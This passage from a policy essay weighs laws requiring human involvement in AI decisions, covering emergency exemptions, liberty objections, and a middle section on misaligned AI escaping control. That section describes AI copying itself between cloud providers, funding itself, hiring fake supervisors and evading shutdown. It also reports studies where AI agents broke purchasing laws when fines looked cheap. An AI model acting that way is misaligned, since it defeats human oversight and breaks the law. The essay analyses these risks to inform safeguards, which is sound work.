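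Little is known about how the waiver affected safety. According to Land Line's *FMCSA reports two crashes under emergency declaration since March 2020*, the FMCSA knew of only two crashes under the waiver by August 2022, both involving propane delivery trucks. One driver had fallen asleep and the other said he was tired. The agency had learned of the crashes from state officials or the companies, so there may have been others. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles drivers covered under the waiver.

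National statistics do not clearly show how the waiver affected safety. A separate rule permanently loosened the limits on drivers' hours in September 2020, while the waiver was in force. CCJ's *FMCSA stops short of saying 2020 HOS changes caused more crashes* reports that crashes and deaths did not change significantly between the two years before that change and the two years after it, and that the injury rate fell. However, inspections after crashes found 17.3 percent more hours violations serious enough to take the driver or truck off the road. The pandemic affected traffic and brought in many new drivers, and an earlier analysis could not tell which drivers had used the waiver, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA to Congress*.

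### Do emergency exemptions become permanent?

Neither suspension became permanent. Britain began to restore limits during the war, and Pencavel cites a historian who dates the general adoption of the 48-hour week to about 1918, so normal hours became shorter than before the war. The truck waiver ended altogether. In 2023 the FMCSA also cut the automatic relief after a state governor declares an emergency from 30 days to 14, and restricted it to the hours limits, when it had previously covered nearly all safety rules.

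But emergency relief can be hard to limit. The truck waiver was originally set for 30 days and lasted about 30 times as long. The FMCSA has since proposed restoring 30 days of automatic relief, though still only from the hours limits. Congress has given heating fuel deliveries a broader exemption, which governors can use for up to 90 days in a shortage. When waste companies asked for a similar exemption, the FMCSA replied that only Congress could create one.

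Governments can also forget what they have learned. The Spectator's *Output and Hours* complained in June 1940 that the minister of supply, Herbert Morrison, was recommending long hours again, apparently for women as well as men. It reminded him that the munitions committee had judged the best working week for women to be 55 hours or less.

Two cases are too few to show what usually happens, and both had features that made the rule easier to restore. The munitions committee knew of no employer who had tried shorter hours and wanted to return to longer ones. Large trucking firms wanted their waiver to end, and they still had drivers who could work normal hours. An insurer that used a 31-month suspension to dismiss its claims reviewers would have to recruit and train new ones, and so would have good reason to lobby against the rule's return. Carve-outs are more likely than suspensions to last,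 because they continue unless someone changes the law.

### The case for letting a rule bend

A rule that allows no exceptions can do serious harm in an emergency, and people may respond by breaking it or demanding its repeal. After a ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, FMCSA extended emergency relief for truck drivers four times. Governors and trucking groups complained that they had to request extensions before they knew how long they would need, and that drivers might delay urgent work while waiting for an answer. FMCSA accepted in its *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions; Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2026) that even rare delays like these are unacceptable.

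In the earlier model, suspending a mandate during an emergency can make it worth more to each firm. Suppose an emergency occurs in one year out of ten and raises the absolute cost of human review from 1 to 10 for that year, because reviewers cannot keep up. The mandate is worth 2 to each firm in each ordinary year and −7 in the emergency year, a total of 11 over the decade. Suspending it during the emergency raises the total to 18.

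If officials let the suspension run on, each ordinary year it covers means a loss of 2. A mandate with an emergency exemption is therefore better than a rigid one unless the suspension covers more than three and a half ordinary years in the decade. If the public would repeal a rigid mandate after the first emergency, the exemption is worth having even if the suspension covers most of the ordinary years. These figures are for a suspension that covers every firm. If it covers only some, the rest also face the competitive penalty during the emergency.

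### Which safeguards work?

The cases offer some evidence on four ways to control an exemption.

| Safeguard | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The truck waiver lapsed when the FMCSA did not renew it | The FMCSA had renewed it for more than two years |
| Outside approval | A WTO panel examined Russia's claim instead of simply accepting it | The panel then gave Russia what it wanted |
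| Reporting | Data on the waiver's use helped the FMCSA decide to end it | Reports began 18 months late and could not show its effect on safety |
| Narrow definition | "Exclusively" keeps mixed uses within the AI Act | National security overlaps with policing |

The truck waiver is the best evidence for combining expiry dates with reporting. An expiry date forces officials to make a decision, and reporting gives them evidence to base it on. The head of the FMCSA said the decision to let the waiver lapse was based on public comments, the state of the pandemic and data on who was using it, according to NACS's *FMCSA Allows COVID HOS Waiver Operations*. Renewal can be cheap. The agency has estimated that requests to extend emergency relief cost applicants and the government about $2,600 a year in total, although state transport officials called its estimates unrealistically low.

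Outside approval matters most when the official who declares an emergency does not bear the risk. FMCSA's *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023) describes one declaration that covered all interstate shipments in December, partly to get more toys into shops for Christmas. A governor who issues such a declaration gains politically from full shelves, but tired drivers also endanger people in other states. The 2023 rule also narrowed the definition of an emergency to exclude most labour shortages, inflation and other market conditions unless they immediately threaten human life. A human-involvement mandate would need a similar limit, because firms will often describe a shortage of reviewers as an emergency.

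A regulator that suspends human review can have people reconsider the decisions later, an option that a trucking regulator lacks. Suppose an insurer has 40 reviewers who can each handle 40 refusals a day, or 1,600 together, and they normally receive 1,200. An epidemic raises this to 4,800 a day for 14 working days, and software issues the 3,200 a day that the reviewers cannot reach. When the epidemic ends, the reviewers have spare capacity for 400 a day, so they need 112 working days, or more than five months, to reconsider the 44,800 refusals that software issued.

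Some patients cannot wait that long for treatment. During the emergency, the insurer could let software approve claims but not refuse them, which is already the rule under Iowa's law on advance approval of treatment. The insurer would then pay for some treatments that a reviewer would have refused, and the government could share that cost to encourage insurers to accept the arrangement.

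## Can a mandate bind misaligned AI and people who ignore the law?

A government has some power over a foreign insurer, which needs a licence to sell policies, and over an exempt agency, which still answers to a minister. Fines work on an insurer because it has money, directors and an address. The government has much less power over a criminal gang, a hostile state or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

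Deterrence also works only if the adversary notices the threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a capable AI outside human control may do none of this. If such a system could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, legal liability and even military force might have little effect on it.

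This turns the main argument for a mandate against it. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument relies on people copying whatever an unaligned AI does, but a mandate forbids them to copy one of the AI's greatest advantages, never having to wait for a person. The rule slows every competitor that obeys it, but not the most dangerous one. People who give up their say over insurance claims can campaign to get it back, but they may never recover from losing control to a misaligned AI. On this view, a society that faces such a rival should delegate as fast as it safely can.

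### How fast could an outlaw catch up?

The earlier limit on outsiders, a third of the competition, assumed their share was fixed, but an outlaw that reinvests its gains would grow. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the world's resources and grows 30 percent a year, while everyone else grows 10 percent. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and rises by a factor of 1.3/1.1 each year. Its resources equal everyone else's combined after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.3/1.1) years, or about 27.5.

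Suppose the authorities seize a fraction s of the outlaw's resources at the end of each year. To keep the outlaw's share of the world's resources constant, they need 1.3(1 − s) = 1.1, which means seizing about 15 percent a year. Seizing 10 percent a year would delay parity to about 74 years but not prevent it. All these growth rates are invented, so the table varies them.

| Outlaw's yearly growth | Everyone else's growth | Years to parity | Yearly seizure that holds its share constant |
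|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 103.4 | 4% |
| 20% | 10% | 52.8 | 8% |
| 30% | 10% | 27.5 | 15% |
| 30% | 8% | 24.8 | 17% |
| 30% | 5% | 21.5 | 19% |
| 100% | 10% | 7.7 | 45% |

A mandate would lower the growth of everyone who obeys it. If a very expensive mandate cut their growth from 10 percent to 8, the outlaw would reach parity less than three years sooner, and the authorities would have to seize 17 percent of the outlaw's resources a year instead of 15. So the objection is right that a mandate helps the outlaw, but the outlaw's own growth rate matters much more. A mandate does the most damage if it slows the people who find and seize the outlaw's resources.

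The calculation leaves out several ways an outlaw could win sooner. It might invent a weapon that makes its small share of resources decisive, or steal resources instead of growing. A single raid that took 5 percent of the world's resources would advance it as far as 11 years of growth at the rates in the main example. It could also threaten others. Christiano imagines a group with 1 percent of the influence that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, a strategy the other 99 percent cannot copy. A commenter on his essay also questions the starting point, because if people deploy AI without having solved alignment, unaligned systems may soon hold most of the resources.

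The calculation also leaves out most of what the majority could do to defend itself. Christiano concludes that a large coalition does not have to copy a dangerous minority, because it can stop the minority instead. How it could do so depends on who is breaking the law.

### Three kinds of outsider

A criminal gang may use AI that follows instructions exactly, but its members still fear prison and need somewhere to spend their money. A state outside the agreement has territory, an army and perhaps its own chip factories, and nobody can arrest it. An AI system acting for itself has no body to imprison and may value money only as a means, but it needs computers and electricity to run.

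A technical defence may work against both misaligned AI and people who ignore the law. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if people could stop a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) from doing harm, they would also be safe from a criminal or rogue state with an obedient one. Nobody has shown that such a defence is possible. Each legal measure works against only some of these threats, because it depends on a weakness that the others don't have.

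### Chips, power and money

Misaligned AI and people who ignore the law still need supplies, and the law can reach most of the people who sell them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, suggest several ways to use this. Specialised AI chips are easy to detect and count, and few companies make them, so a government could require chips that run only certified AI agents. The government's own AI agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a verified identity. Courts could let a person cancel a disadvantageous contract that a lawless AI had induced them to sign.

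These measures should work best against criminals. A gang that rents computing power relies on a company that could face prosecution for serving it. The gang can instead run a freely available model on its own machines, but it has to buy and hide them, which limits how fast it can grow.

A state that makes its own chips and electricity can ignore all this. The export bans that Trager and colleagues proposed would slow down a state that imports chips, but they would also give it a reason to build its own chip factories.

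For now, an AI acting for itself is in a weaker position than a state. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) observes that today's agents typically depend on a human operator for computing power and tools. The paper also considers an agent that could earn money online, pay its own bills and copy itself from one cloud provider to another. Such an agent would no longer need any particular person to keep it running, so arresting or suing its operator would not stop it.

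Identity checks could make this harder. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strict checks on the customers of cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms, including proof that the customer is a person. Cryptocurrency is an obvious way to avoid checks at banks. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that developers should treat an AI's ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because the AI can easily exchange the money for goods and services.

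Even imperfect checks would be useful. If they cut the outlaw's growth from 30 percent to 20, parity would take almost twice as long and the authorities would need to seize only about 8 percent of its resources a year. But *Technical Requirements* describes shutting down an AI as relatively simple while it is confined to data centres and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. It could then be effectively impossible to find out where the AI was running, which would prevent officials from seizing its resources.

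### AI that refuses to break the law

Outlaws would also have a harder time if the AI available to them refused to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which commits any crime that serves the people it works for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a separate evaluation of the proposal, notes that the proposal builds on ordinary agency law, under which human employees must obey the law even when their boss orders otherwise.

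Law-following AI would make a human-involvement mandate easier to enforce against ordinary firms. If an insurer told such a system to deny a claim without the human review that the law required, the system would refuse, so the regulator would not have to catch the insurer afterwards. Firms could still comply in name only, because the system might not be able to tell whether the reviewer had read the file.

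O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect AI agents to follow the law by default. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will do what its principal intends, so an agent may break the law even when its principal wants it to obey. AI agents also lack some of the reasons people have for obeying, such as fear of imprisonment or damage to their reputation, and personal morality (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

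Telling an AI model that the law requires something does not guarantee that it will comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 AI models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When told that the law required a certified supplier, ten of the 12 models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but the other seven complied less often, and compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 percent to 34 percent.

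The fine equalled the saving, so breaking the rule would pay unless detection was certain. Some of the models seem to have treated the fine as a price, as people sometimes do. Modest fines could therefore weaken compliance if firms describe them to their AI systems. Managers' demands and tight budgets also led the assistants to break the rule. But the assistants were mostly open about it. They mentioned the rule in their reasons for 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, so an auditor who read their records could have found evidence.

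Supplying the text of the law may not help much either. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models harmless requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The models acted lawfully in 38 to 55 percent of runs. Giving one of them the relevant legal text hardly changed its performance. Developers have since released much more capable models, but in this test larger models were not consistently more lawful than smaller ones. Reports in 2026 of AI agents taking actions they were not authorised to take are further evidence that an instruction alone does not bind a system.

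Better training may solve some of this, but it would not settle what the law should say, because legislators wrote most laws with people in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful when an AI takes them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. A human-involvement mandate is one way to amend the law for such cases, since it can prohibit an AI from doing alone what a person may do freely.

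Law-following AI would be most useful against criminals, if they could not get an equally capable system without the restriction. It would do little to restrain a state outside the agreement, which can write laws that permit whatever it wants its AI to do. It offers no protection from an AI that is already acting for itself, because an AI that ignores its developer's other instructions may well ignore the one about obeying the law.

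### Exempting defence and policing

A mandate doesn't have to slow the people who protect everyone else, because it could exempt their work. Legislators could require a person to decide insurance claims and employee dismissals but let software block a cyberattack in milliseconds. If the exemption worked, the authorities could pursue an outlaw as fast as they would without the mandate.

Keeping the exemption narrow is difficult. A government could limit it to actions that are urgent and easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a computer or freezing a payment for a day. If software wrongly froze a company's account, a person could restore it the next morning. Longer seizures, arrests and counter-attacks could still require a person, because the harm they do can be hard or, as with a missile strike, impossible to undo.

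Human judgment may matter most when a government doesn't know who attacked it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible was a key need because the international response depended on it. An automated counter-attack could strike an uninvolved state and give it a reason to retaliate.

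The exemption works less well when the outsider is a state. Police can use fast software to chase criminals while insurers keep their human claims reviewers, and neither interferes much with the other. But a state that fears a rival's automated army will want to automate its own, and weapons are among the things people most want humans to control. Exempting defence would therefore remove much of what the mandate was meant to protect. A state that automates its defences may also look to its rivals as if it is preparing to attack.

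### Who restrains the enforcer?

The hardest competitor to deal with is one that does not want what everyone else wants. Carlsmith calls some value systems "locust-like" because they seek only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Two armies that dislike the waste of an arms race can agree to stop, but nobody can make that bargain with a locust-like competitor, because it does not mind the waste. A shared rule therefore cannot succeed by appealing to its interests.

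Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least from systems like these. He does not, however, favour protecting human labour in the long run. The constraints he considers include bans on creating agents with such values and enforced limits on growth, military power and technological progress. He finds them frightening because whoever imposed them would need great foresight and control, and might produce a totalitarian state, or a stagnant one in which nobody could experiment or learn.

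A commenter on the talk thinks such control may be less necessary than it looks. He gives about an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage in a competition to settle other galaxies. If they did, people could protect what they held without policing everyone else. Carlsmith is surprised that anyone is confident about how war in space would go. On Earth, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage may depend on the kind of conflict, and could differ between cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

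Enforcement on Earth could also become dangerous. To seize 15 percent of a hidden outlaw's resources every year, officials would need to monitor data centres, payments and large purchases of electricity. They could use the same information against journalists or political opponents. If AI agents did the monitoring and obeyed every order, the government would no longer need the cooperation of human officials, some of whom would refuse plainly illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a government staffed largely by AI henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny.

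They would therefore begin with government. An agency would have to show that an AI agent reliably followed the law before using it in a sensitive role. They think suing afterwards would be too weak a safeguard, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. But law-following AI can concentrate power too. If every agent followed the latest court ruling, one judge could change the behaviour of all of them in a day. The paper suggests that panels of judges, chosen at random from across the country, hear such cases first.

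A human-involvement mandate could help here by applying to the enforcer. If a person had to authorise each long-term seizure and an independent judge had to approve it, some people could still refuse, but enforcement would be slower. Suppose the authorities could seize 20 percent of an outlaw's resources a year with automated decisions and 17 percent with human ones. Either rate would be enough in the main example, so the public would lose little by requiring human decisions. If the outlaw grew by 40 percent a year, the authorities would need to seize about 21 percent, and neither rate would be enough.

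### Noticing an AI that nobody is supervising

A mandate can't force misaligned AI or people who ignore the law to comply, but it can make them easier to notice. This takes a broader rule than one requiring human review of insurance claims. Suppose the law requires every AI agent that earns or spends money to have a named person who can stop it, and a cloud company hosts 100,000 agents, five of which are acting for themselves.

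Without the rule, 20,000 lawful agents might also run with nobody in charge. If an inspector found an unsupervised agent, the chance that it was a rogue would be about one in 4,000. If the rule reduced those 20,000 to 95, the chance would be one in 20. The company could also shut down any unsupervised agent at once, without first proving that it had done harm.

A rogue AI might pay someone to pose as its supervisor, and a gang could supply one of its members. An inspector could test this by asking the named supervisor to stop the agent while the cloud company checked whether it had stopped. The test would expose some fake supervisors, but not a criminal who really did control his AI, and it would not find an agent running on stolen computers that no company was inspecting.

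Governments may also fail to pass strong enough laws. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025 about 11 kinds of measure. The experts were not very optimistic that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical over the survey's three rounds. The panel was small and answered before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

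Even a strong law would leave the most important work to engineers. Through alignment research, they have to make AI less likely to seek money and computing power for its own ends. They also have to secure capable models against theft and keep them from copying themselves to machines their developers do not control. A human supervisor can do little about either problem if the AI can alter the records she relies on or keep running after she tells it to stop.

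## Is it wrong to forbid people to delegate to AI?

Some people who could easily obey a mandate will still object to it. Suppose a patient has a painful rash. An AI system can diagnose it from a photograph and issue a prescription tonight, while the nearest dermatologist has no appointment for three weeks. The patient trusts the software and doesn't want to wait. A law that requires a doctor to make every diagnosis overrules her decision about her own skin.

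She objects that how she gets advice about her own body is her own affair, and that she wrongs nobody by taking the software's advice unless the rash is something like measles and the software misses it. She also objects that a mandate makes her pay and wait for human involvement that only other people value.

Suppose a doctor's diagnosis costs $10 more than an automated one. Of 100 patients, 70 think a doctor is worth an extra $15 and 30 think a doctor is worth nothing extra. Requiring all 100 to see a doctor adds $1,050 of value at an extra cost of $1,000, a net gain of $50, but the 30 lose $300 between them. If only the 70 see a doctor, the net gain is $350 and nobody loses. The objector can therefore call the mandate wasteful as well as unfair, provided the 30 can opt out without making things worse for the 70.

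### Mill on harm and on Sundays

John Stuart Mill, who had explained why workers might want a legal nine-hour day, also gave the classic defence of choices like hers. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason.

His example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, *On Liberty* says he should be "only warned of the danger; not forcibly prevented from exposing himself to it". By that test, the state could make the software company publish how often its software misdiagnoses rashes, but would then have to let the patient decide.

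Mill would not have admired people who delegated everything. He imagined automatons that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange human beings for them. He believed people develop by making choices, but he thought this justified persuading them to choose for themselves, not forcing them.

Mill thought the law could rightly close most industry for one day a week, though he rejected religious grounds for Sunday laws and condemned attempts to stop Sunday trains and keep museums shut. He reasoned that workers can't keep a day of rest unless nearly all of them do, because those who work on Sunday may force the others to work too. He agreed with workers who feared that they would have to give seven days' work for six days' wages. He did not apply this reasoning to what people did in their leisure time.

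An insurer that automates its claims department is like the Sunday worker, because its rivals may have to automate too. The patient with the rash is more like the museum visitor, because she gains no advantage over other patients, and they will be seen sooner if she gives up her place in the dermatologist's queue. Someone who uses an AI lawyer falls in between, since her opponent may then need one as well.

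### Freedom of contract

The Supreme Court majority in *Lochner v. New York* protected choices about work that Mill would have let the law restrict. New York had limited bakers to 60 hours a week. In extracts published by the National Constitution Center, Justice Rufus Peckham wrote that the freedom to buy and sell labour was part of the liberty the Fourteenth Amendment protects. He saw no reason to treat bakers as "wards of the State", since nobody claimed they were less intelligent than other workers or less able to look after themselves. He also thought the law had no real connection with health.

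Justice John Marshall Harlan replied in dissent that longer hours might well endanger bakers' health, and that bakers might accept them because they were not on an equal footing with their employers. He thought courts should resolve any doubt in favour of the legislature. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented separately, pointing out that laws already interfered with contracts by banning lotteries, Sunday trading and excessive interest. He wrote that the Constitution does not adopt any particular economic theory.

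Holmes's view eventually prevailed. In 1937 the Court upheld a minimum wage for women, and it has since largely stopped using due process to protect free markets, although it has never expressly overruled *Lochner*, according to Milestone Documents' *Oliver Wendell Holmes, Jr.: Dissent in Lochner v. New York*. An American employer would therefore struggle to defeat a mandate on freedom-of-contract grounds. But Holmes argued only that a majority may pass such laws, even foolish ones, so he doesn't answer someone who thinks this mandate is wrong.

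Peckham treated each contract as a matter between one baker and one employer, and ignored the pressure that bakers put on each other. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick denied that this kind of pressure makes a choice involuntary. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all agree on who is most desirable. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick held that the last two still choose voluntarily, despite their poor options, because everyone else acted within their rights. He said the same of a worker who must take a bad job because nobody offers a better one.

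On this view, an insurer that automates because its rivals have done so is acting freely, and the law has no injustice to correct. This holds only if the rivals had a right to automate. If patients have a right to a human decision, the first insurer to automate its refusals violated that right. Nozick's argument also doesn't show that the result is good, since all the insurers may have chosen freely and still wish that someone had stopped them. He would let them sign a contract to keep their examiners, but he would not let anyone force an unwilling insurer to join, so those that signed would still face competition from those that didn't.

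### Is it like selling oneself into slavery?

Mill made one exception that might seem to cover delegating to AI. He thought the law should refuse to recognise a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery. We normally respect someone's choices because we value his freedom, and this choice would end his freedom to make any others. Nozick thought a free system would allow the sale.

The patient gives up far less than a slave, because she delegates one decision and can see a doctor about the next rash. Even someone who let AI run his finances, diet and career could normally cancel the arrangement. Mill accepted that people must agree to many limits on their freedom in ordinary life, as they do when they take a job.

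Cancelling may be difficult. Someone who has let software manage his money for 20 years may not understand his finances well enough to take over. A company could make leaving slow or expensive, or the AI might control the accounts he needs in order to leave. Mill thought people should have some freedom to withdraw from almost any engagement, except perhaps one about money. His reasoning supports a law that lets people cancel any delegation at short notice and recover their records. Such a law would leave the patient free to use the software.

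Delegating to AI is more like selling oneself into slavery when a whole society does it, because the choice is harder to reverse. If nearly everyone relies on software instead of dermatologists for a generation, few dermatologists may be left, and training new ones takes about a decade. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns of an irreversible loss of this kind. But nobody signs a contract that gives up a society's freedom, so refusing to enforce slavery contracts is a poor model for preventing that loss.

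### A right to the better machine

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks the law has this backwards. In *Automation Rights* (2024), she argues that people should have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, and that institutions should sometimes have a duty to use it. In some cases, she would prohibit human intervention altogether. She complains that lawmakers compare AI with perfection instead of with the people it would replace. She wants them to compare the two on accuracy, but also on access, how explainable they are, how easily anyone can trace their failures, how much they are likely to improve, and who is liable. *The Case for Automation Rights*, a shorter article by Lobel, limits the duty to areas where AI "consistently outperforms humans".

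Her examples include:

- **Road transport.** Human error is responsible for 94 percent of serious crashes, by her account. California's governor vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks.
- **Medical diagnosis.** AI can identify some skin cancers, breast cancers and eye diseases more accurately than doctors.
- **Air travel.** Aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet above one another in some airspace if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.
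- **Child welfare.** In one study, software improved caseworkers' performance and reduced the risk of invasive investigations.

The child welfare software assisted caseworkers, so it is weak evidence for removing them. The crash figure does not show how many crashes automation would prevent, because machines also make errors.

The autopilot rule is her best example of a legal duty to automate. But two pilots remain in the cockpit and can take over if the autopilot fails. The 2025 study for Europe's aviation regulator could not show that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as having two. The rule therefore supports requiring a machine for a task while leaving people in command of the flight.

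Recent evidence on diagnosis is more favorable to Lobel. In the 2024 trial with American-style generalists, a language model working alone did better than the doctors, whether or not they had its help. But the trial used written cases, so someone had already questioned the patient and recorded the relevant facts. The result gives the patient with the rash a good reason to want the software's opinion, though it is not strong enough to justify forbidding doctors to overrule the software when they can examine her.

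Even a machine that is better on average may be worse for some patients. If a clinic sees 900 people with common conditions and 100 with rare ones, the machine could be worse for the 100 and still have better results overall.

| | Common conditions (900) | Rare conditions (100) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 765 | 80 | 845 |
| Software alone | 855 | 50 | 905 |
| Software for common conditions, doctors for rare ones | 855 | 80 | 935 |

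Requiring software for everyone would produce 60 more correct diagnoses than using doctors alone, but 30 more people with rare conditions would be misdiagnosed. The option in the last row is best, but it works only if someone can tell in advance which patients have rare conditions.

A duty to automate also restricts liberty. Lobel cites experiments in which patients would give up better health care to have a human decide, and she treats this as a bias that the law should help them overcome. But if the patient with the rash should be free to choose software that other people distrust, another patient should be free to choose a doctor who makes more mistakes than the software. The argument from liberty supports Lobel's right to demand AI, but not a ban on human intervention.

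### Right-to-compute laws

Montana has written a version of the liberty objection into law. Its governor signed the measure on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local governments may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computing includes hardware, software and machine learning. The interest must be of the highest order, and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act gives four examples:

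- ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk-management policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- stopping nuisances caused by data centres.

The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still argue that patients need human review of insurance refusals. An insurer would reply that accuracy audits or a right of appeal would protect patients while restricting insurers less. The state would have even more trouble defending a mandate meant to preserve human involvement for its own sake, because it could not point to a harm the mandate prevents.

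The Act may restrain cities and agencies more than the legislature that passed it. A legislature can usually override its own earlier statute, so Montana could require human review in a later law. The Act also protects computing only for "lawful purposes", and a court would have to decide whether an automated refusal is still lawful once a mandate forbids it.

An earlier version of the bill referred to shutdown capabilities for AI-controlled infrastructure in its title. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, which favours such laws, describes the Act as requiring a shutdown mechanism. But the final text requires only a risk-management policy, so lawmakers removed the part that came closest to guaranteeing human control.

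Lawmakers in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia have proposed similar laws, apparently based on a model bill from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, according to Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026). A committee approved Ohio's bill, but the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* lists no vote by the full House. One of New Hampshire's bills was sent for further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

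Supporters say the government should have to justify its restrictions. Leslie Zellers, whose group tracks state laws that override local ones, told Route Fifty that "your right ends when someone else's right begins", as with bans on indoor smoking. Both sides could accept Mill's harm principle and still disagree about when an automated decision harms someone else.

### Wanting to be bound

One reply to the patient's objection is that people may want a rule to bind them if it also binds everyone else. An insurer that values its examiners, for example, might want such a rule. It would let the insurer act on its own judgment, much as Mill's Sunday law would let workers act on theirs.

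This justifies the rule only to those who want it. Three of the ten firms in the earlier market placed no value on human involvement. A majority can outvote them and perhaps compensate them, but it cannot consent on their behalf.

The reply also depends on competition. Insurers who would all prefer to keep examiners may need a law to do so. But as long as doctors remain available and affordable, patients who want to see one can do so without requiring the patient with the rash to do the same.

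### When the human option disappears

That condition may fail if enough people delegate. Suppose a town's dermatology clinic has fixed costs of $500,000 a year and spends $20 more on each visit. With 10,000 visits a year, it must charge $70 per visit to break even. If patients use software instead for 9,000 of those visits, it must charge $520 for each of the rest. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a related pattern, in which elites get a person while others get automated treatment. Her examples are legal services and the moderation of online content.

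Nozick would say that the people who switched to AI had wronged nobody. People who preferred horses also faced higher prices once most travellers had bought cars, and few would say the law should have banned cars. A higher price for the minority is therefore not enough to justify a mandate. Defenders of a mandate have to show that losing access to a human doctor matters more than losing access to a stable. That is easy to believe when a patient cannot describe her symptoms to a machine.

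Even then, the town could keep its doctors without forbidding anyone to use software. A charge of $50 on each of the 9,000 automated diagnoses would raise $450,000. That would cover $450 of each remaining visit and bring the price back to $70. Those who delegate would pay what they used to contribute to the clinic's fixed costs.

### Power over other people

The liberty objection is much weaker when an institution makes it. A company that dismisses a worker, or an agency that refuses someone a benefit, is deciding about another person's life. Mill wrote that people should be free to act as they like in their own affairs, but not to treat another person's affairs as their own when acting for them. He thought the state should keep close control over any power it allows one person to hold over another. He also called trade "a social act", and thought restrictions on it were wrong only when they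 failed to achieve their purpose.

Many actual mandates therefore take no personal freedom from the people they protect. California's ban on firing workers by software alone restricts employers and leaves workers free to use AI in their own lives (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). A business owner loses some freedom to run her firm as she likes, but her claim to that freedom is weaker than the patient's claim to decide about her own skin.

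But an institution with no right to delegate to AI also has no right to refuse. The state could therefore require it to use whichever decision-maker does better, as Lobel proposes. Supporters of mandatory human involvement still need a positive reason to choose the human.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that there is a general one. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered decisions in which the state gives or denies someone a benefit, or uses its power against them. He examined four possible grounds for a right to have a person decide:

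- **Accuracy.** For tasks that both can do, machines will often make fewer errors than people.
- **Taking part.** People value a chance to be heard even if it won't change the result, but Huq does not think this interest can support a general right to a human decision.
- **Individual treatment.** Governments already rely on population-wide evidence when they require seat belts or vaccines, so he sees no obvious objection to using it for predictions about individuals.
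- **Wider effects.** Human involvement can slow down the use of state power and limit its concentration, but governments could pursue these aims more directly, for example by breaking up concentrated power.

On individual treatment, Huq makes an exception for blame. Suppose an employer's records show that 90 percent of workers with a certain pattern of absences have stolen from it. If software dismisses everyone with that pattern, an honest worker loses her job too, and nobody with the pattern has a reason to stay honest. Using evidence of what each worker did would avoid both problems. But a machine could also use that evidence, so this is an argument for better evidence and only sometimes for having a person decide.

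Huq gives an example of what people can lose by insisting on human decisions. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using software that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over had a far lower success rate. Huq also repeats a case in which human involvement helped. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was refused housing assistance until a conscientious person investigated.

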